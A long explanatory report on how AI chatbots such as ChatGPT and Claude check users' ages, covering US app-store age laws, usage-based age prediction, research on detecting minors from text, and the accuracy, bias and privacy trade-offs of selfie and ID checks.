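The appeals court heard arguments on the appeal itself on 4 August. *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026) describes a debate over whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall. An age check at the entrance to a bookstore would restrict adults' access to lawful speech, whereas with a mall the state could more easily argue that it is regulating purchases. The judges seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

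A trade group withdrew its lawsuit against Utah's law in April 2026, after the legislature took enforcement away from the attorney general and left the group without a state official to sue. Individuals can still sue once the law's duties apply. Louisiana's amendment generally lets developers rely on the app store's age signal, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026).

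The Texas and California laws strike different balances between accuracy and privacy. Texas gets stronger evidence of age, but adults have to prove theirs to the store even if they never open an app meant for adults. Apple objected that such laws could force people to hand over sensitive information just to download a weather app. Under California's law, parents can set up a child's device to send an age group, and no one has to show a document. Adults give up very little privacy, but the law protects only children whose parents set up the device correctly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, nevertheless considers the California law unconstitutional (EFF, 2026).

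Age signals from app stores also make it harder for developers to claim they didn't know a user was under 13. COPPA lets a general-audience company rely on the birthdate a user enters, even if it is false. PPC Land treats a store signal that a user is under 13 as giving the developer actual knowledge, while Wiley's lawyers more cautiously advise developers to analyse whether it creates duties under COPPA. If PPC Land is right, a chatbot developer in Texas can no longer meet its obligations just by asking for a birthdate.

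### What the signal misses

The largest gap is the web, because Apple's signal covers only apps. A 16-year-old blocked from Claude's app can open Claude in the phone's browser and confirm there that they are an adult. Anthropic could in theory apply the app's result to the same person's web account, but Texas requires developers to use the age data only to comply with the law and to delete it immediately afterwards, which may rule this out.

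An early version of AB 1856, a bill amending California's AB 1043, would have closed the gap by sending the signal to browsers and websites too, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB1856* (2026). By July, lawmakers had narrowed the bill and cut the words "and online services" from its title. The legislature passed the narrower version in late August. EFF had argued that the wider version threatened the speech, privacy and security of people who were merely browsing the internet. The objection has force because a signal that reached every website would reveal something about every visitor, though it would also protect more children.

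Old accounts are a second large gap. Apple applies its Texas rules only to accounts created there since 4 June 2026, and Google's signal covers Texas accounts created after 28 May. Most Texan teenagers who had a phone by then fall outside the new checks. Apple's Texas duties also apply only to iPhone and iPad apps, and its signal needs a recent operating system. An app maker reported in *Age assurance in Texas*, a post on Apple's developer forum, that some Texas users could still decline to share their age, contrary to Apple's documentation. The report rests on one developer's testing, and Apple may since have fixed the problem.

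A hypothetical example shows how the gaps combine. Suppose that 100 Texans aged 16 want to use Claude, that 20 of them have app store accounts new enough for the law to cover, and that the store has the right age for 18 of those. The app blocks those 18, but if half of them switch to the browser and claim to be adults, only 9 of the 100 stay out. If the law covered every account and the store had the right age for 90% of them, the app would block 90, but 45 would still get in if half switched to the browser. Old accounts are therefore the larger gap now, but the web will become the larger one as the law covers more accounts.

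Shared devices cause errors that no verification at the store can fix, because the signal describes the account, not the person using it. A child who borrows a parent's tablet appears as an adult, even if the parent proved their own age with a passport. The reverse can happen when a parent uses a tablet set up for a child, but the parent will notice and can switch accounts.

Family accounts can list a child as too old or too young. A parent may have entered an adult's birthdate years ago to avoid restrictions on a child's phone, or may have mistyped the child's. Utah and Louisiana accept a parent's word as one way to establish a minor's age, together with other information from the account, so a parent who says that a 12-year-old is 13 could cause every app to receive the wrong age group. Texas requires the store to verify that the adult has legal authority over the child, which guards against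 a friend posing as a parent but not against a parent who gives the wrong age.

An age that a parent enters when setting up a phone is probably better evidence than one that a child enters when opening a chatbot, because the parent has less reason to lie and the child cannot easily change the answer for one app. But if the store wrongly lists a child as an adult, ChatGPT, Claude and any other service that accepts the store's signal without checking it will also treat the child as an adult.

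## Predicting age from how an account is used

A child who enters a false birthdate, or whose phone lists them as an adult, passes any check that relies on a stated age. Age prediction is meant to catch these cases so that the developer can restrict or close the account. OpenAI has described its system for ChatGPT in more detail than its competitors have theirs.

### How ChatGPT's system works

Teenagers who give their real age at sign-up go straight into teen mode, so prediction matters mainly for accounts whose owners claim to be adults. When OpenAI launched its age-prediction system in January 2026, it said the signals included how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used, patterns of use and the user's stated age. As of late October 2026, its help page also lists conversation topics. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each signal gets, and its lists give only examples.

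The topics a user asks about and the times they are active presumably help predict age because school pupils ask about school subjects and probably keep different hours in term time and in the holidays. But every signal also fits some adults. A night-shift nurse, for example, may be active at the same hours as a teenager who can't sleep. A new account provides little evidence either way.

The model uses the signals to estimate whether the account probably belongs to someone under 18. Users see only an age category in their settings, not a score. When OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would default to teen mode when in doubt, it conceded that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age.

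OpenAI cannot be applying the rule literally, because that would put every new adult in teen mode until their account had some history. Testers at Common Sense Media who opened accounts with a stated age of 19 got the adult version. OpenAI seems to accept a stated adult age until other signals contradict it, and to default to teen mode only when the evidence conflicts.

The case for a cautious default depends on how much worse it is to miss a minor than to misflag an adult. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, *M* the harm of missing a minor, and *A* the harm of misflagging an adult. Teen mode is the less harmful choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, or when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *M*). If missing a minor is ten times as bad as misflagging an adult, the developer should use teen mode for any account with more than a 9% chance of belonging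 to a minor. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 33%. OpenAI has not published its threshold or how it compares the two harms.

Predictions can change, so an account that has been in the adult version for months may move into teen mode. The user receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age, but can ignore both and keep using teen mode. An adult can switch back by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. An account can also leave teen mode if OpenAI's system later predicts that its owner is an adult.

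Once Persona has confirmed that a user is an adult, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so the adult is not wrongly flagged again. But if a family shares the account, it will stay out of teen mode after a parent verifies, even when the conversations suggest that a child is using it.

OpenAI also says users can avoid age prediction altogether by verifying their age, if their settings offer the option. The option does not appear in the age settings of accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult, so an adult who dislikes the profiling may have to email OpenAI to object or wait until the system mistakes them for a minor.

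OpenAI refines the model as it learns which signals improve accuracy. When a wrongly flagged adult verifies their age, OpenAI gets a confirmed mistake to learn from, but it gets no such correction when the model misses a minor. Unless OpenAI looks for missed minors in some other way, it will find it easier to reduce wrong flags than to catch more teenagers.

### How Anthropic looks for minors on Claude

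Anthropic's system appears to depend more on what users write. In December 2025, Anthropic said that its classifiers, small models that scan conversations, flagged users who gave an age under 18. Anthropic then reviewed those cases and disabled accounts "confirmed to belong to minors". It was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age.

By May 2026 the wording had changed. Anthropic now disables accounts "based on indicators of minor activity" and emails the user a link to verify their age through Yoti. Under the December version, Anthropic seems to have confirmed a user's age before closing the account, but now the user may have to prove their age afterwards. According to Gizmodo, the privacy policy that allows for age verification was due to take effect on 8 July.

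| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the developer has described | Topics, hours, patterns of use, age of the account, stated age | Statements of age in conversation and other "indicators" |
| What happens to the account | It stays open in teen mode | Anthropic disables it |
| What a misflagged adult must do | Nothing, or verify to get the adult version back | Verify to get any access back |

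Wrongly flagging an adult does more harm on Claude than on ChatGPT because Claude has no teen mode. Someone who uses Claude for work could lose access in the middle of a project, while a misflagged ChatGPT user can keep asking questions. In the formula above, *A* is larger for Claude, so Anthropic has reason to demand stronger evidence than OpenAI before it acts, though doing so would also mean missing more minors.

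Common Sense Media's 2026 assessment, *Claude*, found that the safeguards missed obvious cases. Its testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 while the 4.6 generation of Claude's models was current. Claude did not remove them or refuse to continue, even with substantial evidence that they were teenagers. It often asked for the user's age before discussing mental health, relationships or sex, and gave more cautious answers if the tester dodged the question. But it did not always ask when given similar prompts, and starting a new chat cleared any suspicion that had built up.

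The testers assessed both Claude's replies and Anthropic's separate account checks. A model can adapt its answer to a user who seems young without anyone closing the account. The assessment probably also predates the May 2026 rules, so Anthropic may have become stricter since.

### Google, Meta and Character.AI

Google has used age prediction on YouTube. *YouTube's AI Age Verification System Falsely Restricts Adult Users* (November 2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, recorded that the system had recently expanded in the United States and was classifying some adults as minors. Those adults lost access to age-restricted videos until they passed another check. If Google applies these predictions to a user's whole Google Account, they would presumably apply to Gemini too.

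In May 2026, Meta announced AI-based measures for placing teenagers in "age-appropriate experiences" (cited in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, 2026). It launched the age checks without accuracy data, as eWeek's headline noted. A corrected age on a Facebook or Instagram account would presumably carry over to Meta AI.

Character.AI perhaps has the most to lose from mistakes, because it does not offer minors open-ended chat. A mistake can give a minor the product that the company withdrew from teenagers, or take away an adult's main reason to use the service. None of these three companies appears to have published the two error rates that would let outsiders compare its system with OpenAI's.

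### How well text reveals a writer's age

Researchers have tested how much a developer could learn from conversations alone. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, the researchers wanted Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds, but Reddit does not show its users' ages. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a set of written rules:

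- A direct statement of age is enough by itself.
- A very strong sign of teenage life, such as a parent's control over the writer, needs one moderate clue in support.
- Without either of these, the post needs at least three moderate clues, such as homework, exams or trouble with classmates.
- Slang, emotional tone and internet jokes are weak clues and never enough by themselves.

The researchers did not treat the resulting labels as verified ages, so there is no error rate for them. The rules are sensible, but an 18-year-old in the last year of high school would easily satisfy them.

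Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured errors in detecting minors from dialogue in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*. They built 8,328 conversations in Chinese, some from anonymised requests for emotional support and others from school textbooks and adult examination syllabuses. In the 1,665 conversations they kept for testing, half of them by minors, no speaker stated an age or school year. They deliberately made the adults hard to tell apart from teenagers, and many were university students or people studying for professional exams.

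Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose model, found 88% of the minors when the researchers asked it to classify the speakers. Of the speakers it labelled as minors, 83% were minors. The researchers then made the model quote evidence from the conversation, gave it similar past cases for comparison, and used another model to revise its instructions, keeping only the revisions that passed their tests. With these changes, it found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the speakers it labelled as minors were minors. Most of the improvement came from misflagging fewer adults.

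Much of the difficulty is deciding whose age a clue describes. A mother may ask about her son's exam, or an adult may recall being bullied at school, and a careless system would count both as signs that the user is young. Zhang and colleagues' system did not label the speaker a minor when the evidence was insufficient, which is the opposite of OpenAI's default.

People also find the task hard. Fifty adults without special training read 40 of the conversations, most of which the researchers had picked for difficulty, and were right 73% of the time. On five borderline conversations they were right 55% of the time, little better than chance.

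The conversations are synthetic and in one language, and real teenagers may write quite differently. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to a real service, and they advise against using such a prediction alone to trigger high-stakes automatic action. Moving an adult into teen mode is arguably not high-stakes if the mistake is easy to correct, but disabling an account comes closer.

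A much smaller experiment shows how a teenager's writing can mislead a model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) used three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old's mentioned season tickets for ice hockey. Six models had to match each answer to its writer's age and sex, and random guessing would get a third of the matches right.

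| Model | Correct matches | Trials in which the 17-year-old's answer went to an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% |

The models did worse when they had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without a list to choose from. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came within three years in only a third of its attempts, and three models never did.

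Lee acknowledges that three short texts that run against the stereotype cannot establish a general error rate. An age-prediction system also has far more data to use than one paragraph. But much of what teenagers type into chatbots is schoolwork, which calls for the formal style that misled most of these models. Lee also found that the three weakest models reported average confidence of 73% to 88% while doing no better than chance. A developer that set its threshold using a chatbot's stated confidence in a user's age could therefore make serious errors.

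### The 12% figure

The figure of 12% missed minors comes from a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026, and summaries of that report differ slightly. According to The Decoder, the system made this mistake in roughly 12% of cases "at times", which could mean the rate was that high only during some periods. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives 12% without that qualification.

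Neither account explains how OpenAI measured the rate. Both also omit several details that affect how to interpret it, including the share of adults the system misflagged at the same threshold.

It is also unclear how OpenAI knew the users' true ages. It could have used people who had proved their age or minors who had stated it honestly. Either sample would consist mostly of honest minors, because the company's records count successful liars as adults. Minors who lie may be more careful about mentioning school, and the system would then miss more than 12% of them. Or they may be younger on average, since children under 13 have to lie to get an account, and younger children may be easier to spot.

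The measurement may date from before or around the launch of age prediction on 20 January, because the Wall Street Journal's report also covered a January briefing on OpenAI's planned adult mode. OpenAI has had most of a year since then to improve the model. If it has a better figure, it has had reason to publish it, but companies often keep such numbers private to avoid helping people evade a check.

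### A test on accounts with a false adult age

Common Sense Media tested the system in August and September 2026. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camp, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. Some told ChatGPT that they were 13 and in middle school.

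No account moved into teen mode, and ChatGPT did not ask anyone to verify their age. Its replies still reflected the user's age, and some correctly gave it as 13. Common Sense Media warns that a parent who sees such a reply may wrongly assume the teen protections are on.

A plausible explanation for the contradiction is that an explicit "I'm 13" may never reach the prediction system as a signal. The chatbot responds to the words in a conversation, while the prediction system, by OpenAI's description, looks at general topics and patterns across the account. That would be strange, because a direct statement of age is better evidence than the time somebody logs in. Anthropic, by contrast, started with such statements.

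The test cannot produce an error rate, however, because Common Sense Media does not give the number of accounts, and a handful would be too few anyway. All the accounts were new, and OpenAI uses the age of an account as a signal, so a week may not have been long enough. The testers were also adults posing as minors. About 140 prompts a day, even spread over several accounts, may not resemble an ordinary child's use of ChatGPT, and a model trained on real accounts could have classified the test accounts as adults for that reason.

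It is also unclear whether age prediction was running on these accounts. OpenAI applies teen mode to "eligible" accounts without defining the term, and it introduced the new teen features gradually. Common Sense Media had no account that it knew the system had flagged, so it could not confirm that prediction was working. It recommends that OpenAI make clear which accounts are subject to prediction and how quickly the protections should start.

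Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a miss rate of 12%. If the testers used three accounts and the system had an independent 12% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing all three would be about 1 in 580. The accounts were probably too similar for the errors to be independent, so the true chance would be higher. More likely, the 12% came from accounts with a longer history, or the system was not yet monitoring the test accounts. Either way, a 13-year-old who opened an account that month with a false birthdate could apparently use the adult version for at least a week.

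The result describes the system as it was in September. Fowler published the wider findings on 7 October in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026). OpenAI updated its help page on automatic age detection the same day, according to *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The signals it lists are ones OpenAI had already described, so the update may have changed only the explanation, not the system.

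### Adults whom the systems flag

Evidence about adults wrongly flagged as minors is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar, reporting on adults stuck in teen mode, suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage subjects were likely causes. That is a reasonable inference from the signals OpenAI lists, but TechRadar had no data on who was affected.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often ChatGPT mistakes adults for teens, because an adult who writes violent fiction will notice teen mode at once, while one who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may hardly notice it. Counting successful verifications would miss adults who refuse to verify their age. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar would rather cancel their subscription and delete their account than send a selfie.

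There is even less evidence for Claude. The offer of reinstatement implies that Anthropic expects some mistakes. For July to December 2025, Anthropic reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. These numbers cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic announced its plans for detecting minors only at the end of that period. They do suggest that people appeal only about 1 in 28 bans, and some misflagged adults may also move to another chatbot rather than appeal.

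### What the error rates mean at ChatGPT's size

The missing rate for adults matters because there are so many of them. Common Sense Media put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion in September 2026, somewhat above the figure OpenAI's staff gave in April. The following illustration assumes 100 million minors, 900 million adults, and a system that misses 12% of the minors. The system would treat 12 million minors as adults and correctly flag the other 88 million. The misflag rates for adults in the table are hypothetical.

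| Share of adults misflagged | Misflagged adults | Minors among all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% |

If the system misclassified 5% of adults as minors and correctly identified 88% of minors, a third of the people in teen mode would be adults. If it misclassified 10% of adults, adults would outnumber minors in teen mode.

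An age-prediction system's flags can be wrong more often in use than in a test if minors make up a smaller share of users than of the test group. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, half the speakers were minors, and the best system was right about 94% of the speakers it labelled as minors. By their figures, it wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. With the same error rates and ChatGPT's mix of ages, it would flag about 90 million minors and 56 million adults, so only 62% of its flags would be right. There would probably be fewer wrong flags in a real population, because Zhang and colleagues chose adults who resembled teenagers.

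The figure of 12 million missed minors is also an upper estimate in one respect, because it assumes that the system must find every minor by prediction. Minors who state their real age are already in teen mode. If the model misses 12% of the other minors, the number missed falls in proportion to the size of that group, as the next table shows. The table's last two columns count only accounts that prediction moves into teen mode.

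| Minors who state their real age | Minors left to find | Missed minors | Minors among accounts moved, if 1% of adults are misflagged | Minors among accounts moved, if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 12 million | 91% | 66% |
| 50% | 50 million | 6 million | 83% | 49% |
| 80% | 20 million | 2.4 million | 66% | 28% |

This holds only if the 12% covers just the minors whose age the model had to infer. If OpenAI counted all minors, including those who gave their real age and whom the model could hardly miss, then the 12 million figure stands and the model is much worse at finding minors who lie. It would miss 24% of them if half of all minors gave their real age, and 60% if 80% did. It is unclear from the press accounts which group OpenAI counted.

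There is also no public figure for how many minors give their real age. Children under 13 have to lie to get an account, but teenagers have some reason to tell the truth. If more teenagers are honest, the system misses fewer minors, but adults make up a larger share of the people it moves into teen mode. If 80% of minors were honest and the system wrongly flagged 5% of adults as minors, adults would receive nearly three in four of the emails announcing a move to teen mode.

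## Checking a face or an identity document

Adults whom OpenAI or Anthropic wrongly flags as minors can correct the mistake through Persona and Yoti, the developers' outside age-checking companies. Both companies can estimate age from a selfie or read a date of birth from an identity document.

### How the two checks work

Facial age estimation starts with a selfie. Software first tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, to catch a child who holds up a photograph of an adult. Someone more skilled may bypass the camera and feed in a fake video. If the selfie passes, a model trained on faces of known age estimates the person's age. The vendor compares the estimate with a threshold and sends the result to the developer.

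Because the model does not identify the person in the selfie, the vendor can delete the image once it has an answer. But the model also cannot tell whether that person is the account holder. A 15-year-old can ask a 27-year-old cousin to take the selfie, which will pass the test for a live person.

Age verification uses facial recognition to match the portrait on the identity document to the user's selfie. For ChatGPT, the document must be valid and show the user's full name, date of birth and face, though the user may cover any identity numbers. Because the document gives an exact date of birth, the check can distinguish someone who turned 18 yesterday from someone who turns 18 tomorrow. Mistakes come from forged documents, unreadable photographs and siblings who look alike. OpenAI says people who cannot take a selfie can use a government ID instead. Unless Persona has another safeguard for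 these cases, a child could presumably pass with a parent's driving licence.

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has confirmed that the user is an adult. If a 16-year-old passes the check by using an adult cousin's face, or because the check overestimates their age, the system that flagged them no longer runs on their account.

### ChatGPT with Persona, Claude with Yoti

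The table compares the two arrangements, using OpenAI's help page as of autumn 2026 and Anthropic's of May 2026.

| | ChatGPT with Persona | Claude with Yoti |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the check | A prediction that the user may be under 18, or the user's own request where the settings allow it | Signs that the user may be under 18 |
| Accepted proof | A live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country | A selfie, an identity document or Yoti's own app, as the user prefers |
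| What the vendor sees | The selfie, and any document with its name, portrait and date of birth | The same, unless the user already has Yoti's app |
| What the developer receives | A date of birth or an age prediction | Pass or fail |
| When the vendor deletes the images | Within seven days | As soon as it has checked the age |
| What happens if the user refuses | Teen mode continues | The account stays disabled |

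Claude users can choose the method that reveals the least about them, but ChatGPT users in Italy may not have a choice, since Persona may require both a selfie and a document. OpenAI also mentions a separate notice that makes verification compulsory for some accounts, sometimes with a deadline, but does not explain what happens to users who miss the deadline.

OpenAI has a reason to want a teenager's date of birth, because the account has to change when the user turns 18. For users whom Persona confirms as adults, a yes or no would be enough. OpenAI may currently hold a user's confirmed birthdate alongside their private conversations, whereas Anthropic does not hold both.

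If a user verifies their age voluntarily and the result suggests that they are a minor, OpenAI may "keep or restore" teen protections. A young-looking adult who takes a selfie to avoid age prediction therefore runs a small risk of ending up in teen mode, at least until they show a document.

### Choosing a safety margin

Neither company publishes the estimated age at which a user passes. Estimates are often wrong by a few years, and with a threshold of 18, a 17-year-old would pass if the estimate were one year too high. Vendors therefore let developers set a higher threshold and ask for a document from anyone whose estimate falls below it. Shops do the same when they ask every customer who looks under 25 for proof of age.

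The following table uses illustrative figures, not measured ones. It assumes that the age estimates are right on average and that their errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 years, so estimates are too high or too low by an average of about 2.4 years.

| Threshold | 14-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
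|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9% | 37% | 9% | Almost none |
| 21 | 1% | 9% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 84% | 5% |

When the threshold is 25 and age estimates have a standard deviation of 3 years, a 17-year-old passes only if the estimate is at least 8 years too high. That is about 2.7 standard deviations, which happens about four times in a thousand. The threshold is only one standard deviation above a 22-year-old's true age, so 84% of 22-year-olds fail and need a document.

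The margin has little effect on people in their thirties. But the adults who take these checks are probably younger than adults in general, because age prediction mistakes students for teenagers more often than it does 45-year-olds. If so, a threshold of 25 sends a large share of wrongly flagged adults to the document check, and the selfie option helps fewer of them than it appears to.

The results also depend on the size of the error. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives a mean error of 3.08 years in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. If errors of that size followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 3.9 years, and roughly 2% of 17-year-olds would pass at a threshold of 25, five times as many as in the table.

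### What NIST measured

NIST tests age-estimation algorithms on around eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives the results, which NIST updates regularly. In the August 2025 edition, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photographs ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. Yoti's newest algorithm in that edition had an average error of 3.3 years. Persona had not submitted an algorithm under its own name.

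For an age check, the average error matters less than the share of minors whose ages the software overestimates by a lot. The next table shows results for Yoti's algorithm at two thresholds on the same photographs. The first two columns of results weight both sexes and six regions of birth equally, and the last weights every age from 18 to 71 equally.

| Threshold | 14-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | Adults aged 18 to 71 who fail |
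|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 9% |
| 28 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 15% |

At a threshold of 25, a margin of seven years, about 1 in 15 of the 17-year-olds passed, compared with 1 in 260 in the illustration. Yoti's average error was larger than the illustration assumes, but that explains only part of the gap. Real errors also do not follow a neat bell curve, and Hanaoka (2025) warns in *FATE*, a presentation on the evaluation, that they can be lopsided. Most young adults fail at this threshold, including 76% of 20-year-olds.

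Some algorithms do better. With the threshold set at 25, Idemia's let 1.9% of 17-year-olds pass, while the worst in the evaluation let 52% pass. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by 15 May 2026 the German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at that threshold, 1.7%. That figure may cover a different mix of ages, so it does not show how much the technology improved in a year. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the rankings change with the threshold, the people in the photographs and the image resolution, so no algorithm is best for every use.

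Some people also get age estimates that are too high or too low from nearly every algorithm. Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST ran 33 algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina had taken over two decades. The algorithms overestimated his age almost every time, often by around five years, and the researchers could not explain why. An age check might therefore repeatedly pass a 17-year-old whose age is overestimated and always reject a 26-year-old whose age is underestimated.

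Other errors vary from one image to the next. In a one-minute video of one of the NIST researchers, the estimates varied even while he sat nearly still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. A second selfie can therefore let a wrongly rejected adult pass, but it also gives a minor another try. In the illustration, a 17-year-old has a 9% chance of passing at a threshold of 21. With three independent tries, the chance would rise to 25%. The true increase would be smaller because part of the error stays the same for a given face, but a developer should probably still limit the number of attempts.

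NIST's evaluation measures how well the software estimates ages. It does not cover the test for a live person, attempts to fool the software, or the use of make-up to look older, all of which also affect how well a check such as Persona's or Yoti's keeps teenagers out.

### What the Australian trial found

Australia's government funded a trial that came closer to real use, with people taking the checks on ordinary devices. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) gives the results for age estimation. Thirteen vendors took part, and most of the roughly 28,000 facial tests were on school pupils. The average error was about 2.2 years for people aged 16 and 17, 2.4 years for ages 18 to 20, and 3.7 years for ages 21 to 30.

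In the trial, Yoti's average error was under two years for ages 13 to 20, well below its error in NIST's tests, perhaps because the photographs were different. Persona's average error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years depending on the group, too wide a range to show how often Persona would pass a 17-year-old as an adult.

The trial's detailed pass rates cover age limits of 13 and 16, but not 18. At a limit of 16, with no safety margin, the software passed 73% of 15-year-olds and 59% of 14-year-olds, and it turned away 14% of 16-year-olds. These results cover six vendors, because the trial excluded two others for consistently poor performance at that limit. In the illustration, only 37% of people one year too young pass. If vendors overestimate 17-year-olds as much as they did 15-year-olds, a threshold of exactly 18 would let most 17-year-olds through.

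The Age Check Certification Scheme calls expecting age estimation to enforce an exact age limit a "fundamental misunderstanding", and recommends a margin on either side of that limit. In its example, a service for adults accepts anyone whose estimated age is 21 or over, refuses anyone estimated at under 15, and asks everyone in between for other evidence.

The trial's and NIST's results point to different margins. In the trial, errors that let minors into an adult service approached zero at a threshold of about 21 or 22. In NIST's tests, several algorithms still passed more than 5% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25. The trial's live selfies are closer to what a ChatGPT user would submit, but NIST's samples are far larger and better suited to measuring rare mistakes. The Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the trial, also certifies age-check vendors, so it is less independent of the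 industry than NIST. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report released* says the preliminary findings contained gaps and "technology friendly claims". The chair of that digital-rights group had resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025. On balance, a developer that wants to keep out nearly all 17-year-olds should not rely on a margin of three or four years.

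### Sex, skin tone and image quality

Pass rates differ widely between groups, which the averages don't show. In the August 2025 edition of NIST's tests, Yoti's algorithm, at a threshold of 25, passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys. Among 17-year-olds born in East Asia, it passed 12% of girls and 2% of boys. Most algorithms passed a higher share of girls than boys, but a few, including one from the Irish company Daon, passed a higher share of boys.

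An algorithm that overestimates girls' ages also wrongly fails fewer women than men. In the May 2026 update, an algorithm from the company Entrust wrongly failed 6% of women and 13% of men, according to Biometric Update. A developer that uses one threshold for everyone may therefore let through more underage girls than boys and ask more men than women for an identity document.

NIST does not measure skin tone and uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. In Hanaoka's figures from April 2025, the average error was smallest for East European men, at 1.8 years, and largest for East African women, at 3.3 years. Newer algorithms have narrowed some of these gaps. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women in February 2026, the lowest for that group so far.

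The Australian trial did record skin tone. Its average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for the darkest. The trial judged this acceptable under the four-fifths rule, an American guideline for spotting discrimination in hiring, because no group's error was more than 25% above the average. This test was lenient, and average error does not show whether the software overestimated or underestimated ages, which determines who gets in. The trial observed more false passes among users with darker skin and acknowledged that its samples of Indigenous Australians were too small. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian's analysis of the trial data found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background.

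Poor photographs increase the error. For people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's average error was 2.4 years on police photographs and 4.3 years on border photographs. According to NIST's *daon_001*, a report card on Daon's algorithm, immigration officers take the border pictures with a webcam, often with the head turned and the face badly lit. The resolution is low, with the pupils only about 38 pixels apart. A selfie from a recent phone has far more detail, but one taken in a bedroom at night may be just as badly lit. Yoti has since submitted a newer algorithm, which led a new ranking based on the distance between the pupils, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. Its results on small or distant faces may therefore have improved.

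### The privacy objection

Selfies and identity documents are both sensitive, and a person whose face leaks cannot change it like a password. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into an outside customer-service provider and might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. The provider had the photos because users had appealed decisions about their age. Adults wrongly flagged as minors on ChatGPT or Claude are in much the same situation.

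Some adults will refuse the check because they do not want their legal identity attached to private conversations, and others have no document to show. According to the Australian trial, Indigenous Australians, recent migrants and young people are less likely to hold official identity documents.

Vendors first reply that they delete the images early. Yoti promises to delete them immediately and Persona within seven days. Yoti's policy leaves attackers less to steal, but users have to trust both companies to keep their word. Estimating age on the user's own device protects the images better, because no image leaves the phone and a breach at the vendor cannot expose one. The Swiss company Privately does this, and in the Australian trial its software usually took less than five seconds even on cheap phones. However, the developer has to trust a result from a device that the user controls, and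 a technically skilled teenager may be able to fake it.

Vendors that delete photographs early also lose some accuracy, because they cannot give their algorithms an older photograph of the same person at a known age. When NIST supplied such photographs, Idemia's average error fell from 3.0 to 2.0 years, and Yoti's from 3.0 to 2.6. This loss seems acceptable, since few adults should need more than one check.

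Another reply is to tell the developer only that the user is over 18. Anthropic's pass or fail result works this way, so the developer can't use the check to link a name to an account, though the vendor still sees the face or document. Someone who already has Yoti's app can avoid sending documents again by sharing an "over 18" attribute from it. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* praises Yoti for such tokens, which Yoti offers in one-time and reusable forms. A reusable token means fewer passport uploads, but a vendor that handles every use of it might learn which services the person visits.

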